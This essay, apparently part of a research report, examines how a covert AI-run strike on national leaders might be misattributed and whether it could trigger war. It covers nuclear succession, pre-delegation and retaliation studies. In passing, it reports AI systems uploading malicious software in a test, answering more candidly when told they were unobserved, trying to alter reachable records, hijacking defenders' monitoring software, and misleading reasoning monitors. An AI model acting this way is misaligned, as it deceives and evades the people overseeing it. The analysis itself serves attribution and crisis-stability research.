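Lohn (2025) describes ways AI could make cyberattacks harder or easier to attribute in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. When AI replaces people in an attack, it removes clues that those people would have left. If Russian and Chinese hackers use the same model to write their code, the code does little to show which of them was responsible, and either could tell the model to imitate somebody else. But AI can also help investigators combine far more data, and might give them an answer while it is still useful instead of months or years later.

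Lohn also lists clues that would survive even if an AI carried out the whole attack: the motive, the location and ownership of the computers involved, and the communications of leaders or commanders. If the attacker were a rogue AI, the computers would probably be the most useful clue. Looking for a motive would lead investigators back to the rival, and there would be no orders to intercept. But if an intelligence service with good access to the rival's communications intercepted none, that would be some evidence of the rival's innocence.

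The strongest experimental evidence that AI makes attribution harder comes from Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 published profiles of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, and had it imitate each group in attacks on simulated networks defended by other AI agents. It broke into a simulated company in all ten attempts, but the defenders held it off or fought it to a stalemate in all ten attempts on a simulated military network. In the ten successful attacks, 55% to 80% of its techniques appeared in the official profile of the group it was imitating. Balassone and colleagues argue that analysts could plausibly mistake such attacks for the real groups' work, and that individuals can now pass for state hackers.

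They did not test this on any analysts. Hacking groups share many techniques, so a good match with one group's profile does not show that an analyst would blame that group rather than another. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the AI took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to control their machines, although none of the profiles described this. A technique that recurs when the AI imitates different groups might help investigators recognise the model.

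Like officials, AI tools for investigators might leave an AI off the list of suspects. *AURA* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that uses reports on past attacks to help identify who was behind a new one. Most known attackers are people, so a tool of this kind might attribute a rogue AI's attack, with high confidence, to whichever human group the AI resembled.

Lohn suggests that investigators who captured an intruding agent might question it, or watch how it behaved in a sealed environment, to find out what it was meant to do. Anthropic has tried something similar with Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository during a test. The model gave inconsistent answers about whether it might have caused harm, and was more willing to admit the possibility when told that no outside observer would see its reply. Even with the model, its written reasoning and a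 record of its actions, Anthropic changed its mind about why the models had attacked real targets. In July it thought they had done so because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it considered that reasoning biased, and thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

So far, it seems fairly easy to recognise that an AI ran an attack, but harder to tell who was behind it. Recognising the AI may not stay easy. Speed, volume and careless repetition gave the agents of 2026 away, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that the individual moves in the Hugging Face intrusion were not new. A more patient AI would be harder to tell from a human hacker.

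### A rogue AI mistaken for a rival's weapon

Panda worries that a government might detect an AI and mistake it for an adversary's weapon. The likelihood of that mistake depends on how readily states use such weapons. In the earlier calculation for deaths in many capitals, investigators who doubted the rival's losses gave the rival a probability of 0.78, a rogue AI 0.21 and other humans 0.01. Suppose they now discover that a machine ran the attack. The probability of this was 1 if a rogue AI was responsible and 0.2 if other humans were. The table shows the result for different assumptions about how likely the rival was to use a machine.

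| Chance that a guilty rival would leave the attack to an AI | Rival state | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

The discovery that an AI ran the operation makes a rogue AI the chief suspect if states hardly ever let AIs run such operations, but barely changes anything if they nearly always do. This evidence therefore becomes less useful as armed forces and intelligence services adopt autonomous systems. Officials may also be slow to consider an AI acting alone. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by three specialists linked to Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls this a blind spot, finding that defence planning has traditionally looked for states and human groups.

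International law would treat a rogue AI differently depending on where it came from. Malik and colleagues explain that a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, regardless of who or what carried out the act. If a military cyber command deployed an AI that killed foreign leaders, the state could hardly escape responsibility by showing that the AI had acted on its own.

If a private company's AI carried out the attack, the company's home state might not be legally responsible. The International Court of Justice holds a state responsible for a private group's operation only if the state had effective control of it, and the court has ruled that financing a group, equipping it and choosing its targets was not enough. By that standard, the United States would not have been responsible for OpenAI's agents. But a frightened government might see little difference between a rival's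 armed forces and a company that supplied them with AI.

### What would speed identification

Developers can search only the records they have kept. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it still had transcripts from January and could repeat the search once it knew that the first had missed some. Copies that agents cannot reach are particularly valuable because agents have already tried to alter records they could reach. Lohn notes that companies can log what attackers do with AI models on their servers, which might let investigators trace an attack. There would be no such record for widely available models.

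A legal duty to report incidents could have saved weeks in the Medicare case, where OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the intrusion before it told Services Australia. Such a duty would not have shortened the nine days the news then took to reach the prime minister's office. After a decapitation strike, a warning that sat unread in a public inbox for 36 hours might arrive too late to prevent retaliation against the wrong country. Governments would therefore need an emergency contact who could reach the new leaders immediately.

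Some developers already volunteer information about misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners when it considers this appropriate. A legal duty to report would matter most when the developer's own model was at fault, because the company would then have a reason to delay disclosure.

Malik and colleagues propose a different kind of notice, which would require a state to inform a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for certain offensive operations. If a rival later accused the state of a decapitation strike, the state could point to dated records that contained no such authorisation. The accuser would need a lot of trust to accept that the records were complete. Malik and colleagues also found that at most one of the six democratic oversight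 bodies they examined could lawfully receive such a notice today, and that China has no comparable body.

Outside assessors could make a developer's account easier to believe if they had enough access. METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all their data covered a single week. They disclose that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their post, except the general terms of the work. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. Anthropic later gave METR much broader access to its records and staff, for an initial eight weeks.

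Eight weeks would be a long time for a government considering retaliation. METR and Redwood are also American, so Beijing would have little reason to accept their conclusion that no American had ordered the killing of its leaders. Assessors from several countries would be more credible, but governments would have to agree before a crisis began on who the assessors were and what they could see.

Investigators also need AI tools that work on real attack material. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run on their own machines, and to test it before they need it. After the intrusion, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to more capable models through a programme for trusted security users. Governments could arrange such access in advance, but it would be unwise to rely on a model from a developer whose AI is among the suspects.

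An attacker's records can also mislead the software that reads them. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its past incidents, those that read a model's written reasoning missed the malicious software upload, because Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. Investigators would be safer using models from several developers and checking the most important findings by hand. Kaspersky's researchers exposed the forged North Korean fingerprint through such a manual check.

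## Who can order retaliation once the leaders are dead

Carefully checking who carried out the strike takes days at best, and someone with the authority to retaliate might not wait. Step 4 of the decapitation argument depends partly on who holds that authority in the first hours after the leaders die, and on whether they left orders. This matters most for nuclear weapons, because the states that have them usually let only one person or a very small group order their use.

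### Succession in law and in practice

American law lists 18 people who could succeed a dead president: the vice president, the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the 15 heads of cabinet departments. If an attack had an independent 90% chance of killing each of them, all 18 would die only about 15% of the time (0.9^18 ≈ 0.15), so the country would probably still have a lawful president. Russia's constitution names only the prime minister as a stand-in for the president. The same attack would kill both 81% of the time, and the survivors would have to improvise. Britain has no legal line of succession to the prime minister, though The Irish Times' *Theresa May to be briefed on protocol for firing nuclear weapons* mentions "nuclear deputies" who take charge if an enemy kills the prime minister.

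A lawful successor can do little until the armed forces know whom to obey. On 30 March 1981 a gunman badly wounded President Reagan in Washington while Vice President George Bush was on an aircraft in Texas. As surgeons operated on Reagan, the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told reporters that he was in control at the White House until Bush returned, and that he was next in line after the vice president. In fact, the law put two leaders of Congress ahead of him. Haig also argued with the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who had raised the readiness of some bomber crews after learning that Soviet submarines were a little closer than usual. Meanwhile FBI agents had collected Reagan's clothes as evidence, along with the card he needed to identify himself when ordering a nuclear strike.

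All this happened after one man was wounded, while every successor was alive and the gunman was in custody. Weinberger's order is the most relevant part because it shows a cabinet member could take a step towards mobilisation without the president. After a worldwide decapitation strike, officials in a dozen capitals might take similar precautions, and each government would see the others' without knowing who had ordered them.

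The law of succession and the military chain of command can also put different people in command. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes notes of a March 1964 meeting between President Johnson and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. If commanders could not reach the president or a vice president, power would pass to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary. There was no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House came next. If Johnson had died in an attack that spring, the Speaker and McNamara might each have believed that he was in command.

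Some successors may not have known what authority the generals had. In a draft memorandum from the Johnson Library, reproduced by the National Security Archive (2022), an adviser recommended that the president decide which successors needed to know that nuclear authority had been delegated. The adviser also wanted the president and vice president to coordinate their travel so that one would always be at the seat of government and in instant communication with the military command centre.

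### American orders that named the enemy in advance

Pre-delegation means authorizing subordinates in advance to use weapons if the leaders are dead or cut off. American planners had a practical reason for it. A 1978 study by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that a president in Washington during a nuclear attack could command the forces until he was killed or try to escape, "but not both" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2012).

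President Eisenhower began giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, starting with weapons for air defence, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified documents. In late 1959 he approved broader instructions that let top commanders respond quickly with nuclear weapons in specified emergencies, according to the Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

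Censors have removed much of the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which gave instructions to the commander of the American strategic bombers and missiles. One legible passage covers a case in which a nuclear attack on the United States has occurred and the commander cannot communicate with the Joint Chiefs. Officers had to confirm the attack by procedures the president had approved. The parallel *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told that commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. Both passages suggest that Eisenhower wanted retaliation to be certain but not impulsive.

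By 1964 the instructions were code-named Furtherance. President Johnson approved a revised version that March, which he understood to be basically the same as the one Eisenhower had approved and Kennedy had kept. Burr reports that if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whether or not either country had launched it.

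On 14 October 1968 Johnson's advisers asked him to change this. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* record Clark Clifford, the defense secretary, recommending that the orders allow a response against either country but not both, and that they allow a limited response, since an attack might be small or accidental. Commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. They would also receive two documents instead of one, the second being a reference guide to nuclear agreements with other countries. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the change essential and said of the existing orders, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the new instructions the next day.

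The old orders specified the targets in advance, so commanders did not need to find out who had attacked. Better forensic work could not have saved China, however unlikely it was that China was responsible. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, had raised a similar problem in 1960, when American planners drew up the first unified nuclear war plan. He objected that it was unfair to attack China if China had done nothing. A later version of the plan let the president spare particular countries. Burr infers that the 1964 Furtherance instructions contained no such exception for China, in which case the option of sparing it would have ended when the president died.

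The 1968 change made it necessary to ask whether the Soviet Union or China was responsible, but the notes still mention only those two suspects. The choice Clifford described did not allow for any other attacker. The orders for a nuclear war therefore contained the same error an investigator would make by leaving a rogue AI off a list of suspects.

Even so, the president's death alone was apparently not enough to trigger Furtherance. The instructions applied when the president was dead or missing and the country was under attack. The Eisenhower version was in force when Kennedy was murdered in 1963, and no commander used it, but this is a limited test because the vice president took over the same day. If a covert strike had also killed the vice president and the defense secretary, a commander might have treated the killings themselves as an attack on the United States. The legible parts of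 the documents do not show whether he would have been entitled to do so. After October 1968 the mistake would have been less terrible, because the killings would have justified only a conventional response.

Nobody outside the government knows what instructions exist today. Burr wrote in 2012 that it was not publicly known whether pre-delegation survived in some form, or whether plans to protect the president's successors had replaced it.

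### Russia's Perimeter system

An arrangement is fail-deadly if losing command leads to retaliation instead of preventing it. The best-known example is Perimeter, a Soviet system that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a reference work on Russia's arsenal, describes rockets that carry a transmitter instead of a warhead. They would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and codes to missiles that had lost all other contact.

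The chapter lists three conditions for a retaliatory strike without a direct order from the supreme commander:

- The command system's equipment must confirm that it has lost contact with the supreme commander.
- Sensors must record nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
- The supreme commander must have authorised this kind of retaliation beforehand, probably during a crisis.

If all three hold, officers at a central or reserve command centre can launch with their own codes.

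Accounts differ on how much of Perimeter is automatic. RAND describes an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, and lists a false indication of attack from that system as one of three main ways an inadvertent nuclear war with Russia could start. According to the chapter, the original design would have fired the command rockets automatically unless someone stopped a countdown, but planners thought this too dangerous and seem never to have deployed it. Warrior Maven's *This might be Russia's scariest doomsday weapon* quotes the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system and also says that duty officers in a deep bunker control the final step. In both of the more detailed accounts, a human launches the rockets. This makes a fully automatic Perimeter less likely, though the two accounts probably draw on some of the same people.

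Under these conditions, a covert strike that killed Russia's leaders without a nuclear explosion would not activate Perimeter. It could also make an ordinary launch harder. In the Soviet system, the supreme commander could transmit a launch order only after the early-warning network had signalled a missile attack. To strike first, he and the defence minister would have had to order officers to create that signal by hand, a safeguard against one leader starting a war alone. If both were dead and no missiles were coming, the remaining officers might have been unable to launch until successors took over.

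This is less reassuring given that Russian doctrine, as the chapter describes it, allows a first strike in response to an attack on key parts of the command system. A new president could argue that killing the supreme commander was such an attack. The technical account is also old. According to it, there is almost no information about Russian command and control, and it relies mainly on a few publications from the 1990s. Warrior Maven reports that Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the missile forces, said Perimeter had been "improved" but did not make clear what he meant. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand during a public quarrel with President Trump, which suggests the system has value as a threat but doesn't show how it now works.

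### Britain's letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's nuclear-armed submarines. Forces News reports that each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe. The letter contains the captain's orders in case a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain and everyone in authority is dead. The options are thought to be retaliating, not retaliating, using the captain's own judgement, or joining an ally's forces.

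UK Defence Journal's *Keir Starmer faces sobering task on first day* gives the same two conditions, a devastating nuclear attack and an incapacitated government. Killing the prime minister would therefore not meet them, even if the designated deputy died too, because the navy would still be transmitting and the captain could tell that the country still existed.

An older rule came closer to treating silence as an attack. *Letters of last resort* says that in 1983 the captain of a British Polaris submarine was to open a preliminary letter from the head of the fleet if there was an evident nuclear attack or if British naval communications had ceased for four hours. That letter set the conditions for opening the prime minister's. Killing politicians does not silence naval transmitters, but a rule based on silence could mislead a captain if an attacker or an accident disabled the transmitters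 at the same time.

Communications sometimes fail for unclear reasons. Campbell (2026), in *Key UK Nuclear Deterrent Link Destroyed Over Yorkshire*, describes the catastrophic failure of a relay system for the Trident missile submarines in September 2026. The Ministry of Defence would not say whether the weather or sabotage had caused it. There is no sign that any crew mistook the failure for an attack, as one would expect if captains make several checks before opening the safe.

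Andy Burnham took over writing Britain's letters to its nuclear submarine captains when he replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, but nothing public suggests that the rules changed. *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby) reports that the Ministry of Defence said it had no information on the options. The Cabinet Office does have some but declined to release it (Pashby, 2026, *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders*). It is also not public how a captain told to retaliate would know whom to strike if no government were left to identify the attacker.

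### North Korea's law

North Korea is the clearest exception to the pattern. In September 2022 it adopted a law under which "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command of its nuclear weapons. The strike would follow an operation plan decided in advance (Davenport 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). The attack need not be nuclear. TASS's *North Korea legally seals its nuclear status* lists a non-nuclear attack on the country's leadership among the circumstances in which the law permits nuclear use.

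The word "automatically" in North Korea's nuclear law need not mean that a machine would order retaliation. In The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N Korea nuclear law*, Panda expected the arrangement to depend on people, such as a senior party official who would confirm that Kim Jong Un had been killed during a conflict. In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, the South Korean defence analyst Lee Sangkyu considers it excessive to read pre-delegation into the law. Lee compares the planned system to Perimeter and expects North Korea to need a long time to build it.

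A constitutional amendment of March 2026 fits Panda's reading better. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) translates the new Article 89, which gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and says he "may" delegate authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. The institute calls this the country's first mention of nuclear delegation. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the article probably publicises plans that already existed in 2022. Either way, it provides for an organisation of people to make the decision. Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026) reports that North Korea itself put the amended constitution online in November.

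Several news stories in 2026 described the amendment as a new order to launch automatically if Kim dies. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* quotes such an order from a "revised Article 3", but the wording is from the 2022 law, and the translated Article 89 contains no such order. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* traces the claim to a South Korean intelligence briefing. The difference matters after a surprise attack because a law that orders a strike applies even if Kim made no preparations for his death, while a clause that lets him delegate helps his generals only if he did so while he was alive.

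South Korea has plans to strike the North's leadership, and Kim cited them when he presented the 2022 law. If he died in a covert strike, South Korea would be the obvious suspect, and his officials would have a plan for attacking it. They might carry out that plan before they learned that the South Korean and American presidents had died in the same hour.

They might also hesitate. A threat of automatic retaliation may deter an attack, but once Kim is dead, carrying it out would probably lead to the destruction of the country his successors have just inherited. Davenport doubts that a law passed by a largely symbolic legislature would stop Pyongyang from changing its policy. If so, the law wouldn't stop a successor from ignoring an order to launch either.

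### Standing orders or nobody in charge

Whether decapitation makes war more likely depends first on what the survivors' instructions count as an attack.

| Arrangement | Would a covert, non-nuclear strike on the leaders be enough? | Enemy named in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Furtherance, before October 1968 | Unclear, since it also required an attack on the country | Soviet Union and China together |
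| Furtherance, after October 1968 | Unclear, but the response would be non-nuclear | Soviet Union or China |
| Perimeter | No, on the reported conditions | Not public |
| Letters of last resort | No | Not public |
| North Korea's 2022 law | Yes, if officials judge that hostile forces did it | "Hostile forces", in practice probably South Korea and the United States |

Cold War planners could treat the death of the whole leadership as part of a nuclear attack, because little else could have caused it. After a covert decapitation strike, officers would find their leaders dead but see no missiles on radar and no damage to their cities. Under Perimeter and the British letters, they would then have to wait for a successor. Standing orders can therefore restrain an angry general as well as empower one, because they give him no authority to retaliate until a nuclear weapon goes off.

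The table leaves out most of the nine nuclear-armed states, including China. China's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, which would rule out a nuclear response if its leaders were killed by non-nuclear means. But China has not published what its officers should do if the leadership is gone. India announced in 2003 that it had approved alternative chains of command for nuclear retaliation, but did not say who was in them.

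These gaps could matter more than the known danger in North Korea, because small errors about each of eight states can add up to more than a large error about one. As an invented example, suppose that after a worldwide strike North Korea had a 20% chance of launching under standing orders, and each of the other eight states had a 1% chance. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one launch would be about 26%, most of it from North Korea. If each of the other eight had a 5% chance instead, the probability would be about 47%, most of it from the states whose arrangements are secret or seem safer.

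The danger would also be greater if a false warning of a nuclear attack arrived within hours of the strike. Leaders with years of experience might distrust the warning, but officers whose leaders had just been killed would have a reason to believe it. If a Russian leader had authorised retaliation during a crisis and then died, two of Perimeter's three conditions would already be met.

Starting a conventional war takes far less authority than launching nuclear weapons. Governments restrict the use of nuclear weapons with codes and procedures, but local commanders can usually move troops, and may fire in self-defence. The Japanese officers at Mukden started a war without any order from Tokyo. A decapitation strike would remove the people best placed to stop such officers, and fighting could begin even if nobody inherited the nuclear codes.

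Confusion over who is in charge probably makes a deliberate nuclear war between the great powers less likely during the first day, at least if the reported conditions are accurate and still in force. But the confusion does not last. Poland had an acting president within hours of the Smolensk crash, and once a successor has full authority, retaliation is again an ordinary political decision.

Confusion over who holds authority would also make it harder to fight the AI. A government with nobody entitled to start a war may also have nobody who can make a treaty with a rival or let foreign inspectors examine its leaders' bodies. Some urgent defences would be less affected, since a minister or senior official can often order a compromised data centre isolated without waiting for a new president.

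## Whether unproven blame leads to war

A new president who suspects a rival state of murdering their predecessor can still decide not to go to war. Famous cases alone cannot show how often that happens. A fairer test would also include obscure attacks on leaders and a comparison group.

### Attempts that killed and attempts that missed

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares assassinations of national leaders with failed attempts. An earlier draft (Jones and Olken, 2007) gives detailed figures. Jones and Olken searched the archives of three American newspapers and found 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them, the attacker fired a gun, set off a bomb or used another weapon, and 59 leaders died. They left out coups, as well as plots uncovered before anyone attacked.

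Countries where an assassination attempt failed are a better comparison than countries in general, because assassins tend to strike in troubled countries, and an attempt is more than twice as likely during a war. If countries that lost a leader later had more wars than other countries, the earlier trouble might explain both the assassinations and the wars. But once an attacker has fired, whether the leader dies is largely a matter of luck. Hitler escaped a bomb in a Munich beer hall in 1939 because bad weather had grounded his flight, so he left early to catch a train. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator, and killed several bystanders. If so, the countries where the leader died should otherwise resemble those where the leader lived, and later differences between the two groups are probably due to the death.

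In its simplest form, the effect Jones and Olken estimate is

β = (average outcome after a killing) − (average outcome after a miss)

with adjustments for the type of weapon and the number of attempts that year. The weapon matters because guns killed their target about 30% of the time and bombs only 7%. Jones and Olken also checked whether the two groups of countries already differed before the attack, in eight respects that included democracy, recent wars and the leader's age. Only population differed significantly. With eight independent comparisons, at least one such difference would turn up by chance about a third of the time, so this is no great cause for concern.

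Jones and Olken then compared each country's wars one year after the assassination attempt with its wars one year before. The leader's death had no detectable effect on whether a new war began. In countries already fighting a smaller conflict, a killing made the conflict 33 percentage points more likely to intensify. In wars with more than 1,000 battle deaths, it made the fighting 25 points less likely to continue. Both effects are uncertain because each was at best on the edge of statistical significance, and the second disappeared when they looked only at the years after 1945.

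The result on new wars is weaker evidence than it looks against step 4 of the decapitation argument, the step from suspicion to mobilisation or retaliation, because a government can accuse a rival of an attack whether or not its president survives. If accusations led to war equally often in both cases, Jones and Olken would find no difference between killings and failed attempts, even though both were causing wars.

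Jones and Olken's second analysis compares years with an attempt to similar years without one. In countries at peace, conflict became more common after both successful and failed attempts. This could mean that attempts provoke wars, but Jones and Olken warn that it may only show that attempts happen when war is already coming. An attempt can even be the war's first strike, as when American forces tried to bomb Saddam Hussein on the eve of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This second result bears on blame, which their first hardly does, but it is much less reliable.

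A small risk could also go unnoticed in a sample this size. If each killing had a 2% chance of starting a war between states, there would still be about a 30% chance that none of the 59 killings did. But if a strike hit twelve capitals and carried the same 2% risk in each, the chance of at least one war would be about 22%, assuming the risks were independent.

The study cannot settle the question, mainly because countries' responses to a simultaneous strike would not be independent. Every country in the data lost its leader, or nearly did, while almost all other governments were working normally. Rival leaders could deny involvement, and allied leaders could urge patience. The presidents of Rwanda and Burundi, who died in the same aircraft, are the only pair on the list killed in one attack. A worldwide strike would leave no comparable group of unharmed countries, and each successor's actions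 would depend on what the others were doing. Most of the attackers in the data also acted alone, so relatively few of these cases can have involved an unproven accusation against a foreign state.

### Cabinets that could not be sure

Exercises can test more directly how people respond to unproven accusations, by presenting players with an attack and a doubtful suspect. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes three such games run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played American cabinet members meeting after a deadly cyberattack on the United States. At the end of each game, the organisers asked the players whether the country was at war.

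| Suspect | Confidence in the attribution | Deaths | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Very low | A few, indirectly | 60% |
| China | Low | Tens | 82% |
| Iran | High | Thousands | 89% |

In the Russia and China games, an existing crisis apparently made up for much of the missing proof. In the Russia game, an attack on the power grid left millions of people without heating in winter. One security company blamed the Russian government, another blamed independent hackers, and the National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. Six of the ten players still considered the United States to be at war with Russia, partly because, in the scenario, Russia was renewing its offensive in Ukraine. The China game took place during a blockade of Taiwan. Harding and colleagues report that its players did not seem to regard the blockade, the disruption of military communications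 or the poisoning of Chicago's water as enough for war on its own, but nine of the eleven thought the three together were enough.

Players who thought they were at war with Russia did not want to bomb it. They discussed moving an aircraft carrier group, sending more troops to Poland and attacking Russian-funded mercenaries in Africa. One opposed even moving forces, for fear of a miscalculation, and another complained that "we are not sure who to impose costs against". The Iran players, by contrast, called for military strikes at once, and some wanted to overthrow the government.

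The games cannot show that doubt about the culprit restrained the first group or that certainty freed the last to act, because the death toll and the weakness of the suspect changed along with the certainty. Harding and colleagues acknowledge the problem and want to run 30 to 40 more games that vary one factor at a time. A decapitation strike would also combine the factors in a way none of the games did. The suspect would have nuclear weapons and the evidence would be poor, as in the Russia game, but the deaths would be deliberate and impossible to ignore.

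Identifying the AI responsible might not prevent a war, because a government might punish a rival for killings by the rival's AI even if it accepted that nobody had ordered them. The players did not ask whether the attacker had intended to cause so much harm, and when the organisers raised the question, most said that it did not matter. But the players were judging states that had meant to attack, though perhaps not to kill, and they might have been more forgiving of a state that had not meant to attack at all.

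### What the public would support

New leaders would have to explain to an angry public why they were or were not retaliating. Jardine, Porter and Shandler, in *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to cyberattacks. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), a typical question might present one case in which intelligence agencies were 70% certain that China was responsible and another in which they were 40% certain that Britain was. Respondents chose whether to retaliate, and against whom.

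Public support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but people demanded less proof against some countries than others. At 50% certainty, they leaned more towards retaliation when the suspect was China than when it was England (Georgia Tech, 2024). Hostility would therefore put an innocent rival at risk in two ways. It makes the rival look guiltier, as in the earlier calculations for one capital, and it makes people readier to punish the rival even when they think it no more likely to be guilty than a friend.

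Researchers disagree about how much the damage from an attack affects public support for retaliation. Hedgecock and Sukin, in *Responding to uncertainty* (2023), varied the attack's type and scale and the certainty and timing of attribution. Support for retaliation was high at every scale, and the certainty and timing of attribution had the largest influence. Kreps, in *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, found that American deaths sharply increased support for airstrikes, while agreement between the two parties about the culprit increased it less. In an experiment described in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), support for harsher responses rose steadily with how severe people thought the attack was, though they generally preferred to retaliate by cyberattack. The disagreement matters less for a decapitation strike, since almost everyone would consider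 the murder of a president severe.

The most recent experiment, Sukin and Hedgecock's *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026), surveyed cadets at the US Military Academy (735 of them, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Research on gray-zone conflicts*). Some read about attacks that a state could deny because it had used hackers or an armed group it sponsored. These cadets were more likely than those who read about undeniable attacks to want a response more severe than the attack itself, but they chose less intense responses.

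Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder, which helps explain how both results can be true. On a ladder with ten rungs, climbing from the second to the fourth is fairly safe, while climbing from the eighth to the ninth might bring ruin. People are therefore more willing to climb after a minor attack, but they still end up lower than someone who merely matches a major one. Sukin and Hedgecock place deniable attacks near the bottom, partly because states tend to use them when the stakes are low.

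The murder of a head of state would rank near the top even if the killer stayed hidden, so the reassuring half of the result may not apply. Sukin and Hedgecock also separate deniability from uncertainty. Russia denied sending the soldiers without insignia who appeared in Ukraine in 2014, though there was little doubt that it had. After a decapitation strike, an innocent rival's denials would sound much like Russia's, and officials who remembered Ukraine might disregard them.

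All of these experiments measure what people say about an invented attack. Real governments have been more restrained, at least in response to cyberattacks. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) reports that optimists argued no state had yet answered a cyberattack with an armed attack it considered warranted, while pessimists replied that states were coming closer to causing deaths and major destruction outside wartime. This record is of limited help here, because the cyberattacks that governments tolerated had not killed their leaders.

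### The open attack on Iran

A government that loses its leader and knows who is responsible may retaliate before a successor is chosen, as Iran did after American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei in February 2026. Iran's constitution gives a dead supreme leader's duties to a council of the president, the head of the judiciary and a senior cleric until a clerical assembly chooses a successor. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf on the first day of the strikes.

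Iran's response weakens two common reasons for expecting restraint, that a decapitated government will be too disorganised or too frightened to retaliate. Its surviving officials had only just taken over, and both states they fired at had nuclear weapons, but they fought back immediately.

But Iran was also under bombardment, and would almost certainly have fired back if Khamenei had survived. It had fought both countries the previous June and had eight months to plan for another attack. After a covert strike, the survivors would have no incoming aircraft to respond to and could not be certain where to aim. The Iranian case shows that a government can retaliate without its leader, but it is weak evidence about whether a government would retaliate on suspicion alone.

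South Korea's response to an older attack on its government is more encouraging. On 9 October 1983 a bomb at a mausoleum in Rangoon, then the capital of Burma, killed 21 people, including four South Korean cabinet ministers. President Chun Doo-hwan, the target, escaped because he was running late. Burmese police caught two North Korean officers, one of whom confessed, and Burma broke off relations with North Korea. South Korea had far better evidence of who was responsible than the survivors of a covert strike would have, yet it did not attack the North. But Chun was alive to restrain his generals, and a successor might not have managed it.

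### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

A government that believes a rival is guilty has an urgent reason to act if it fears that the rival is about to strike again. Without that fear, it can wait for the investigation to finish before punishing the rival, because acting sooner would not save leaders who are already dead.

The argument for striking first can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose the rival's next attack would do damage D if the government waited for it, while a war that the government started itself would do damage B, which is smaller because the first blow destroys some of the rival's weapons. If p is the probability that the rival will attack, striking first reduces the expected damage only when

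p > B / D

The probability p is the chance that the rival will attack, which is different from the chance that it killed the president. A guilty rival might have wanted only the president dead. If the government is 90% sure of the rival's guilt, and thinks a guilty rival has a 40% chance of following up with an attack, that contributes only 0.36 to p. If striking first would reduce the damage by 30%, so that B/D is 0.7, the government does much better to wait.

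An innocent rival might attack too, because it fears that its accuser is about to. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If an innocent rival would attack 30% of the time, p rises only from 0.36 to 0.39. But these probabilities would change as the governments reacted to each other. When one disperses its bombers as a precaution, the other sees preparations for war and takes precautions of its own, which gives both more reason to fear an attack. The process would start from a worse position during an existing crisis, because forces would already be on the move.

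The ratio B/D differs greatly between pairs of states. The United States and Russia keep many of their weapons on submarines at sea, which a first strike would probably miss. For them B is close to D, so p would have to be close to 1. A state with a few missiles in known places may lose them all if it waits, so a lower p could be enough. Great powers could therefore be fairly safe from this reasoning even if a smaller nuclear state is not.

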